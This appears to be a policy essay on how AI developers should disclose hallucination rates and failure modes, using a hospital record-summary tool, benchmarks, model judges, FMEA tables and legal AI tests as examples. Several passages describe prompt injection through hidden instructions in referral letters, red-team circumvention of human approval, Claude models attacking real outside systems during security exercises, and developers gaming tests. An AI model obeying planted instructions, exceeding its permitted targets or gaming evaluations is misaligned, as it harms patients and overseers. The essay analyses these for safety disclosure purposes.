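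The measures conflict sharply in the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, must therefore be about 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would think LFM3-1.7B about seven times as reliable as Claude Fable 5.2.

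A small model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer most questions. Suppose it answers 50 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 76 wrong and declines the other 874. Of the 950 questions it didn't answer correctly, it got 76 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 8%. But 60% of the 126 answers it gave were wrong. The equivalent figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is at most about 13%.

Recognising ignorance can also be easier for a model that knows very little. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can decline, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how likely its answer is to be right.

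The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 20 questions in 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 80 it did not get right, or 25%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 40 of the questions it used to decline. It now gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, so its rate has doubled to 50%, although it makes the same mistakes as before. A law that set a maximum for this rate could penalise a developer for making its product more useful.

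The net score can also mislead. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. The best score then was 4.8. Models have since improved greatly, so such a model would no longer rank so well, but no single figure can distinguish a well-informed model from a cautious one. A developer that publishes a model's hallucination rate should have to publish the model's accuracy and abstention rate from the same test.

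### Why accuracy scores encourage guessing

A rule that required developers to report only accuracy might increase hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) explains why in two parts, the first about how models initially learn and the second about how developers then test them.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. It can learn spelling thoroughly because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model has little to go on if the date appears in the text only once. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, the model's error rate on such facts at this stage will be at least roughly the fraction of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model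 should invent at least about 20% of all the birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage that. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. That test might still give an honest "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

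The usual remedy, familiar from school exams, is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. The paper's main addition is to state the penalty in the question itself, so that the model can adjust its caution to the size of the penalty.

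To test this, the researchers had four leading models of the time answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This safeguard looked harmful under ordinary scoring because it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. But when each wrong answer lost one point, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

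The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a useful safeguard, but it can't show how much of the hallucination in today's products results from that incentive. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, whose newer model looks much better when errors are counted, though that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Adding a single instruction had a still larger effect. In the paper's own run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly. With the instruction that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess if unsure, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, which is nearly ten extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. A developer could therefore declare a higher accuracy under the EU's AI Act by encouraging its product to guess. It could also report a lower hallucination rate by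 instructing the product to be cautious during the test, then removing that instruction before sale.

A regulator could use the same formula to decide how cautious a product should be. If wrongly telling a doctor that a patient has no allergies is 99 times as bad as a correct answer is good, the system should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Choosing that ratio requires medical judgement, and the ratio would be different for a question about visiting hours.

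### Disagreement over what counts

Even with a fixed denominator, someone has to decide which statements are hallucinations. Developers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that checks another system's output, because human review is slow and expensive. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions can change the measured rate severalfold.

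Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers from three small language models to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. For example, if the question is who painted *Guernica* and the reference answer is "Picasso", the answer "Picasso, in 1937" is true but includes a date that the reference doesn't support. A human annotator marked such additions as correct and counted only contradictions and false claims as hallucinations. By that standard, 51% of the answers from one of the models, Mistral-7B, contained a hallucination.

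The researchers then gave the same answers to model judges. GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of the Mistral answers when its instructions focused on support from the reference, and 59% when they said to count only contradictions and false claims. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 54% and 52%, so it seems to have applied the first set of instructions much more leniently than GPT-5.4 did. True additions explain much of the gap. When the researchers cut the extra detail from answers, the share of correct answers that a judge wrongly flagged fell from 53% to 23%.

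Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right standard for summaries. A patient's record is also much fuller than a one-word reference answer, so it will omit fewer true statements. But if the record lists metformin and the draft says "metformin, a diabetes drug", a strict judge might still flag the explanation. A sensible rule would count every unsupported statement about the patient as a hallucination, but count general medical explanations only if they are false.

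Judges can disagree widely even with identical instructions. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They built one version on a Granite model and another on a Qwen model, and asked five judges to mark 200 responses from each. The judges had to flag any response that presented something invented or unsupported as fact, or that added patient details nobody had provided.

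| Judge | Granite coach: share flagged | Qwen coach: share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 11.5% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39% |

Nobody knows which judge was most accurate, because no dental expert graded the responses. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 responses that no other judge flagged, and these could be errors the others missed or false alarms. Granite-4.2-30B was probably too lenient, since it often passed responses that at least two other judges flagged.

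A developer that tried all five judges could truthfully advertise a rate of 3.5% for the Granite coach without mentioning the 21.5%. At the hospital's volume, those rates correspond to 35 and 215 flagged summaries a day. Rates from different judges are therefore useless for comparing products. Rates from the same judge may be more useful, because all five judges flagged the Qwen coach more often than the Granite coach, although for four of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

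Using people instead of models would help, but it wouldn't settle every case. In the study of news summaries, Atasoy and colleagues rechecked summaries where two model judges disagreed with each other or with the experts' original label. Where both models contradicted the label, the new reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and could read the models' reasons before deciding, which weakens this as evidence against human markers. Working independently, they still disagreed with each other on 12% to 17% of these difficult cases.

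A rule should require the developer to publish its marking instructions, name the judge that applied them, and report how often the judge agreed with human experts on a sample of the same outputs. A statistician can use that sample to partly correct the hallucination rate for the judge's mistakes.

### The accuracy paradox

Li, Yi and Chen argue that regulators who rely too heavily on accuracy may create new harms, a problem they call the "accuracy paradox". They still want developers to improve accuracy, but they consider it insufficient.

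Their most practical argument is that people check a system less as it becomes more accurate, so the remaining errors do more damage. They say that even a system that is wrong only 0.1% or 0.2% of the time poses serious difficulties in law or medicine, because users struggle to tell which answers are wrong. At those rates, a clinician who reviewed 20 drafts a day would see a faulty one only about once every 25 to 50 working days, and would find it hard to stay alert for it.

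Less checking could cancel out an improvement entirely. In the hospital example, staff check 70% of drafts line by line, so about six of the 20 faulty drafts a day go unchecked. If an update halved the number of faulty drafts to ten, but staff then checked only 40% of drafts, about six faulty drafts would still go unchecked. If staff checked even fewer, patients would be worse off than before the update. Nobody has shown that staff would relax that much, but the Romanian hospital survey did link greater trust to less checking.

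Li, Yi and Chen also argue that a system can mislead people without stating anything false. It may leave out the main qualification, or present one side of a dispute as settled. Over a long conversation it may drift towards whatever the user seems to believe, and a test of single questions won't detect this. They add that warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" do more to shield the company from liability than to help the user.

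A rate that accounts for severity partly addresses this criticism. Suppose the record states that a patient's chest pain settled but that a heart test is still pending, and the draft mentions only that the pain settled. The draft contains no false or unsupported statement, so it would score as perfect on a simple hallucination rate. But by Asgari and colleagues' standard, the omission is a major error because it could change the patient's treatment. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that the harm from a wrong answer depends on its context. An invented weight limit for a lift, for example, matters more than an invented meaning for an acronym.

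Severity ratings don't solve the problem of excessive trust. A developer that advertised "only 0.1% serious errors" might make staff less careful than one that advertised 99% accuracy. Disclosing how many errors clinicians catch would help more with that problem. Severity ratings also depend on judgement, so they will add to the disagreement between evaluators.

Other parts of the argument apply mainly to general chatbots. Li, Yi and Chen worry that if millions of people consult the same few models, they will come to hold the same opinions and lose the habit of thinking critically. They may be right, but a patient-summary tool is unlikely to have much effect on the diversity of political opinions, and a hallucination rate could not measure that effect. A disclosure rule for high-risk uses can reasonably leave that problem to other laws.

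### A rate for the hospital's summary system

Suppose the developer tests the summary system on 1,050 past records. The system declines 50 of them and drafts 1,000 summaries, which contain 20,000 claims. Expert markers find the following.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 60 of 20,000 claims | 0.3% |
| Summaries with at least one unsupported claim | 40 of 1,000 summaries | 4% |
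| Summaries with an invented diagnosis | 10 of 1,000 summaries | 1% |
| Summaries with an unsupported claim that could change diagnosis or treatment | 12 of 1,000 summaries | 1.2% |
| Records the system declined | 50 of 1,050 records | 4.8% |

The 12 serious cases are eight invented diagnoses and four wrong drug doses. Two of the ten invented diagnoses are excluded because they were trivial, such as an old ankle sprain. Omitted allergies, which are not hallucinations, make up the rest of the system's 2% failure rate.

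If allowed to choose, the developer would probably advertise 0.3%. The most useful headline figure for the hospital is 1.2%, because it is measured per patient summary and excludes harmless errors. Artificial Analysis already uses a similar measure in a legal benchmark, where it checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to any that contains a material hallucination. The rule should also require the 4% figure, because a hospital may disagree with the developer about which errors are serious. It should require the counts behind each rate as well, to prevent the kind of doubt that arose over what Pieces Technologies had counted.

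The number of declined records matters because the developer can lower the error rate by having the system decline records that are prone to errors. Suppose half of the 12 serious errors occurred in the 100 longest files. If the developer set the system to decline those files, the serious error rate would fall from 1.2% to about 0.7%, and clinicians would have to write another 100 summaries themselves. That might well be worthwhile, but the hospital can judge it only if it knows how many records the system declined and what kind they were.

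The system can also abstain within a summary, for example by writing "allergy status not found in the record". This is correct, and much safer than "no known drug allergies", if the record contains no information about allergies, but it is a dangerous error if the record lists an allergy. Markers must therefore check each such statement against the record before accepting it as an abstention. Otherwise, a developer could reduce its hallucination rate by making the system claim that it found nothing.

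## How should failures that a single error rate misses be listed?

A disclosure rule should require a separate entry for each serious failure, stating what goes wrong, what triggers it, how it can harm people, and how often it happened in tests, if this was counted. Engineers already draw up such lists using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and researchers have begun to apply it to language models. The rule should leave out FMEA's traditional last step, which multiplies three scores into one number and can make a deadly failure look no worse than a nuisance.

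### What a hallucination rate leaves out

*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* compared six models on medical cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 12.3% of the time overall, but 16.7% of the time on rare diseases and only 6.9% on cases that tested for anchoring, which means clinging to a first impression. A clinic for rare diseases would want to know the 16.7% rate. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 both failed 7.6% of the time overall. They differed by only two answers on rare diseases and two on anchoring, which could easily be chance, and they did equally well in the third category, spotting risks from treatment itself.

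Omissions are probably the most dangerous failures that a hallucination rate ignores. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases produced advice that could have caused severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harmful advice and harmful omissions, and all six did worse on omissions. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions but 0.09 for harmful advice, so it would look almost harmless if judged on harmful advice alone.

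Those studies tested medical advice, whereas the hospital's system summarises facts. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the hospital's case. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from what doctor and patient say, and found a serious omission in 15.4% of the notes. That is close to the 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a pilot in which doctors reviewed their own AI-drafted notes. But omissions made up only 23.1% of all the errors that Fox and colleagues counted, against 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Omissions' share of errors depends on how many other errors the reviewers count, so a rule should require disclosure of how many summaries contain a serious omission.

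An average can also hide poor performance for a group of patients. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 daily summaries draw on records partly written in another language. If the system fails in 11 of these and in nine of the other 900, its overall error rate is still 2%, but the rate is 11% for the first group and 1% for everyone else.

Sometimes the user introduces the mistake. A clinician might ask for a summary of a patient's epilepsy when the record doesn't mention epilepsy, and a system that tends to agree with its users may include the diagnosis. A test that uses only neutral requests won't reveal this, so the developer would have to put false assumptions into some requests and count how often the drafts repeat them.

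An attacker could also manipulate the system by hiding instructions in a document it reads, such as a referral letter. An ordinary failure rate means little here because the attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The consequences grow if the hospital lets the system act as an agent, for example by ordering tests or sending letters without waiting for a person. A hallucination can then become a wrong action and influence later steps (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) analysed 170 episodes of unsafe agent behaviour and traced 143 to four causes: poor reasoning about what the agent had authority to do (48), giving in to an attacker's pressure (40), misreading the context (29) and failing to think through consequences (26).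 The researchers analysed only unsafe episodes, so these figures can't show how often agents are unsafe, but they do suggest that a hospital should restrict what an agent can do instead of relying on its judgement.

Some failures involve the people who use the system. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, exploited ways around human approval more consistently than any other weakness, partly because people tire of approving requests. People can also trust a system too little. In a randomised study of 101 doctors, Wu and colleagues found that AI assistance improved the doctors' answers, but that the doctors often left out good recommendations the AI had made. A developer can find such problems only by testing its product with the people who will use it.

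### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA began in the American military in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to Barsalou's *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022). A team with varied expertise reviews a product or process before anyone uses it. For the summary system, the team might include a software engineer, a ward doctor and a pharmacist.

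Analysts first write down each of the system's functions, such as listing the patient's allergies, and ask how it could fail. For example, the system might leave out a penicillin allergy. They then look for causes, such as the allergy appearing only in a scanned letter, and trace the effects through to the patient, who may receive penicillin and die.

Next, the team scores the failure from 1 to 10 in three ways. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, and 10 means it could endanger someone's life without warning. Occurrence measures how often the cause arises. Detection measures how likely existing checks are to miss the problem. The team then decides which failures to fix, makes the changes and scores those failures again.

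The scores in this table are invented.

| Function | Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List allergies | Omits a penicillin allergy | Only a scanned letter mentions it | A doctor prescribes penicillin | 10 | 6 | 8 | 480 |
| List diagnoses | Adds epilepsy | The clinician's request wrongly mentioned it | Years of needless drugs | 7 | 3 | 9 | 189 |
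| Treat documents only as information | Obeys an instruction hidden in a letter | The model confuses records with instructions | A false list of medicines | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Copy drug doses | Writes ten times the right dose | The model loses a decimal point | A fatal overdose | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Give dates of routine appointments | Gives the wrong date | The record lists two clinics | A wasted trip | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

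The invented epilepsy scores 9 for detection because the clinician who checks the draft already believes the patient has epilepsy. The tenfold dose scores 3 because this hospital's pharmacy software flags most impossible doses.

Even without the scores, the hospital would learn more from the table than from a 2% failure rate. The hospital could scan old letters for allergies, or tell staff not to mention a suspected diagnosis when they request a summary. The findings of Fox and colleagues would similarly help a clinician with two minutes to check a note, because the errors were concentrated in allergies and medicines, invented details of the patient's identity, and invented physical examinations during telephone consultations.

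### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The product in the last column is the "risk priority number", which runs from 1 to 1,000. Companies traditionally used it to decide which failures to fix first. The overdose (10 × 2 × 3) and the wrong appointment date (3 × 5 × 4) both score 60, though only the overdose may kill the patient.

Multiplication treats the scores as quantities, but they are closer to rankings. A death is not three and a third times as bad as a wasted trip, even if their severity scores have that ratio. Multiplication also lets a good detection score offset a terrible severity score. Some AI companies still multiply the scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a score between 1 and 64.

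In 2019 the American and German car industry trade bodies published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a rating called Action Priority, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. A "high" result means the team must improve its safeguards or justify the ones it has, a "medium" result means it should, and a "low" result leaves the choice to the team. Barsalou gives the example of one failure with scores of 10, 6 and 2 and another with scores of 2, 6 and 10. Both sets multiply to 120, but the first failure is life-threatening and gets a high priority, while the second is barely noticeable and gets a low one.

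However, Action Priority wouldn't separate the overdose from the wrong date, because both get a low priority in the table in Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*. The omitted allergy and the hidden instruction get a high priority, and the epilepsy gets a medium one. A low priority for the overdose may be sensible for engineers deciding what to work on next, since the pharmacy software will probably catch it. But another hospital may not have that software, and its managers would want to know that the system can get a dose wrong by a factor of ten.

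The same problem appears with real scores in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), in which nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres scored 63 possible failures. The traditional method, which also selects any failure with a severity of at least 8, identified 30 as high-risk. Action Priority selected seven of those 30. The shorter list is easier to act on, but it excluded a collision between the machine and the patient, which had a severity of 9.

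The physicists disagreed most about detection, even after discussing it, because their hospitals had different equipment and routines. A developer that sells to 100 hospitals can hardly give one detection score that is right for all of them.

A disclosure rule should therefore use FMEA's columns but not either way of combining them. Developers should list every failure above a set severity, however rare they think it is, using defined severity classes like those for aircraft. They should replace the occurrence score with a measured rate where they have one, and the detection score with the share of errors that clinicians caught in a test.

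### Published lists of AI failures

FMEA seems to work reasonably well for medical summaries. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) assembled eight experts, who agreed on 14 failure modes and adapted the three scores to five-point scales. Reviewers then used the failure modes and scales to assess 36 discharge summaries that a language model had written from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. By the second round, the reviewers reached moderate to substantial agreement on which failures were present, and good agreement on severity and detectability. Four patients are too few to show how often the failures occur, but the study suggests that different people can fill in such a table consistently.

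Developers could also use a much shorter list. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* examined a system that takes patients' medical histories. It sorted the system's errors into five types and rated each error's severity as low, medium or high. The types were omissions, unsupported additions, overinterpretations, misclassifications and reversals, in which "no chest pain" might become "chest pain". A regulator could start with those five for any product that summarises records.

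Failures of agents are harder to list because the lists keep growing. Microsoft used an FMEA to produce its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, and had added seven categories by June 2026, including goal hijacking, session context contamination and visual attacks on agents that operate a computer screen. Vinay's *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists 15 failure modes with a different emphasis, such as changes in behaviour after an update and poor performance caused by cost-cutting. *AgentDoG2* (2026) lists 21.

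A law that had copied Microsoft's first list would have been out of date in 14 months. A better law would name a few broad categories that every developer must address and have the regulator maintain the detailed list. The regulator would need to be careful about borrowing severity ratings, since *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns that its own ratings reflect only its authors' judgement.

A disclosure rule should define each failure by what an agent observably did, as *AgentDoG2* does, and ignore the agent's supposed motives. Two inspectors with the same log could then agree on whether the failure occurred. *AgentDoG2* also has a category for actions that each pass their own check but together break a rule. FMEA tends to miss such cases because, as Barsalou notes, it examines failures one at a time.

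### Failures better described by their triggers

A single error rate is almost meaningless for failures that are very rare in ordinary records but very likely in particular circumstances. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that its models had broken out of a test environment. In September, a fuller assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident.

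All four incidents arose in similar exercises. The instructions told Claude to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The instructions also didn't say which systems it was allowed to attack. In seven runs of these exercises, Claude ended up attacking real systems.

Anthropic found the six runs in the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 23,500. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and all seven runs amount to about one in 69 million of those. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The rates differ so much because hardly any of the 481 million transcripts contained the circumstances that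 set off the behaviour.

Anthropic also tested which circumstances affected the model's behavior by replaying part of one incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model accessed or attacked the company's system in about 69% of the replays. Adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed the rate (67%), but a notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero.

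A developer could use these results to write a useful entry: "If told to attack a practice target, the model may attack real systems that it can reach. Disconnect the network, and state which systems are off limits." A security company could act on that advice, but not on a rate of "one in 69 million". Stating which systems are off limits worked in every replay, but the replays were all of one incident, so the entry shouldn't promise that it always works.

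Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything and the released products have safeguards that the tests left out. It is also cautious about what the simulations show, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

The company's explanation of the incidents changed within two months. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. The facts about what the models did and what triggered it remained the same. A rule should require those facts first and treat any account of the model's reasoning as provisional.

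Some feared failures have no incidents to count. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) works through an FMEA entry for a model that learns to deceive its human reviewers, and describes the occurrence as "low but non-zero". A score of 2 out of 10 would be less honest, because it would imply a precision that no incident data supports.

### What "known or reasonably foreseeable" should require

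Anthropic had already published examples of milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models. But it didn't anticipate the incidents in pre-release testing, because it had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and couldn't be solved without going beyond the permitted targets. A rule limited to "known" failures would have required it to disclose only the milder behaviour.

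Even so, the incidents were arguably foreseeable. Test environments are often misconfigured, and a team doing an FMEA would normally ask what happens if the barrier between the test and the internet fails. That question is easier to think of afterwards, which is the main difficulty with any standard based on foresight.

"Known" should at least cover everything in the developer's test results, complaints and logs, whether or not a manager has read it. "Reasonably foreseeable" should cover what a competent search would have found. Colorado's law lacks such a duty to search, while the Pieces settlement comes close with its phrase "reasonably knowable". To make the duty enforceable, a rule would have to say what the search must include:

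- an FMEA of the finished product, with people who will use it on the team
- a comparison with the regulator's list of failures and with incidents involving similar products
- deliberate attempts to make the system fail, including with one safeguard at a time switched off
- a search of the developer's own logs and customer complaints.

Checking only against a list isn't enough. Fox and colleagues searched their notes eleven times for known kinds of error and a twelfth time for anything else. They found one failure that the published lists didn't cover, in which a clinician took back a treatment but the note recorded it as given.

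The developer should also disclose how it searched for failures, because a search can miss some. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts with internet access, including the fourth incident. A hospital can learn more from "no successful attacks in 2,000 attempts" than from "no known attacks", which may only mean that nobody tried.

A small company can't search 481 million transcripts, but it is unlikely to have that many, and language models have made searching easier. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues had physicists and engineers use four models to look for failures that experts had missed in radiotherapy planning software. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes how to list agents' possible failures by working systematically through the tools they can use, and then check how many of those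 failures existing tests cover. People would still have to discard the implausible suggestions.

A court or regulator should judge a developer's search for failures by the methods and published knowledge available when the product was released. Otherwise, developers may object, every failure would look foreseeable once it had injured someone, and they would protect themselves by listing everything imaginable. A developer that did the required search competently and still missed a failure should have to add it to the list but shouldn't be punished for the original omission. Some companies would search only as a formality, but they would still find more failures than under a rule that rewarded them for not looking.

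### Disclosing security weaknesses

An entry about a security weakness can help attackers as well as hospitals. In many of the most damaging attacks that Microsoft's red team carried out, the team first had to extract details of how the system was built, and it often got them simply by asking. If a developer published those details, attackers could skip that step.

Most of the information a hospital needs is much less sensitive. The developer of the summary system could state that text in a referral letter can alter the list of medicines, that this happened in three of 200 attempts, and that staff should compare the list with the pharmacy record. It could give the wording that altered the list and the details of the system's design only to the regulator.

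Weaknesses often affect more than one company's product. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal for a central body that would take flaw reports from outsiders on a standard form and coordinate communication between developers. It also calls for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, because many companies' terms discourage such testing. A hidden instruction that works on one summary product may well work on a competitor's, so the first product's developer should warn the others before publishing anything that would help someone reproduce the attack. Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a similar deadline would stop developers from keeping the details secret indefinitely.

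Developers might also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing failures. Wanting to keep an omitted allergy from competitors is not a good reason for secrecy. The security exception should cover only details that would help someone carry out an attack. Developers should always have to disclose that a weakness exists, how severe it is and what precautions a hospital can take.

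## Under what conditions must a system be tested for its figures to hold in use?

A failure rate will hold in use only if the developer tested the same product that the deployer will use, on inputs like those it will receive. For the hospital's summary system, the product includes the language model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves and any tools it can call. No test can match every hospital, so a rule should make developers describe their test conditions in enough detail for a hospital to see where its own differ. The rule should also require separate failure rates for different kinds of input, so that a hospital can estimate its own rate.

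### Why the product is the unit to test

A change to any part of the summary system can change its failure rate, even if the language model stays the same. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that search legal texts and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Each system combined one of four models with either BM25, which searches for matching keywords, or E5, which searches for passages with a similar meaning. The 317 test questions covered the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim for two of the models.

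| System | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with BM25 | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4 with E5 | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 36.2% | 22.0% |

Replacing GPT-4 with the newer GPT-5 would have reduced hallucinations for a developer using BM25 for retrieval, but increased them considerably for one using E5. Nobody could have predicted this difference by testing the two models alone. These were research systems, but commercial products have the same parts.

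Hacker and colleagues cite the objection that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, although many harms arise in the systems built on them. A disclosure rule would have the same flaw if it accepted the model maker's hallucination rate in place of the product's.

The clinician's check is also part of the system, but the developer should report its effect separately. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and reviewers in the test catch 14, the developer should report fault rates of 2% before review and 0.6% after. A hospital with hurried staff can then ignore the second figure.

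### Tests of legal research products

The best-known test of finished products is more than two years old. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered 202 questions in advance, typed them into the products' web pages as a lawyer would, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what the answer said.

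Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and the Westlaw tool on about 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database, including the Westlaw tool, which itself appeared to run on GPT-4. But the vendors had promised much better results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked about opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that a different judge had decided.

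Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, either declining to answer or citing nothing. Among complete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about a fifth and Ask Practical Law AI in more than two-fifths.

The researchers chose many questions to expose weaknesses, so these rates are not estimates for everyday legal work. In 22 questions the user had misunderstood the law, and another 70 concerned rules that had changed or differed between courts. The results also soon became outdated, because LexisNexis released a new version of its product after the tests ended in April 2024.

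Outsiders can struggle to run such tests. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the researchers released their first results. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, has since tested other products, but only with their makers' cooperation. In February 2025 it compared four legal products on seven tasks, such as summarising documents. Lexis+ AI withdrew, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

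According to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, Vals AI's October 2025 test put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four outscored the lawyers who answered the same questions, and ChatGPT did almost as well as the specialist products. The test used a more lenient standard than Magesh and colleagues did, since an answer needed only to be "substantially correct" to count as accurate. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part. A legal duty to test would at least stop companies from opting out.

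*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026, whose author admitted copying legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That count doesn't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, but it shows that many errors get past the people who are supposed to check for them.

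### What the developer should report

| Condition | What to report | Why it matters for the summary system |
|---|---|---|
| Version and set-up | Model version, instructions, search method and tools | A new search method may miss scanned letters |
| Inputs | Where the records came from, and the share of each kind | Long files may cause more errors than short ones |
| Languages and groups | A separate rate for each | An average can hide errors in records partly in Spanish |
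| Conversation length | How many requests each session contained | A clinician may ask for several changes to one draft |
| Repeated runs | The number of runs per record, and all the results | One record can produce both a good draft and a faulty one |
| Hostile inputs | Which attacks testers tried, and how many worked | A referral letter may contain hidden instructions |
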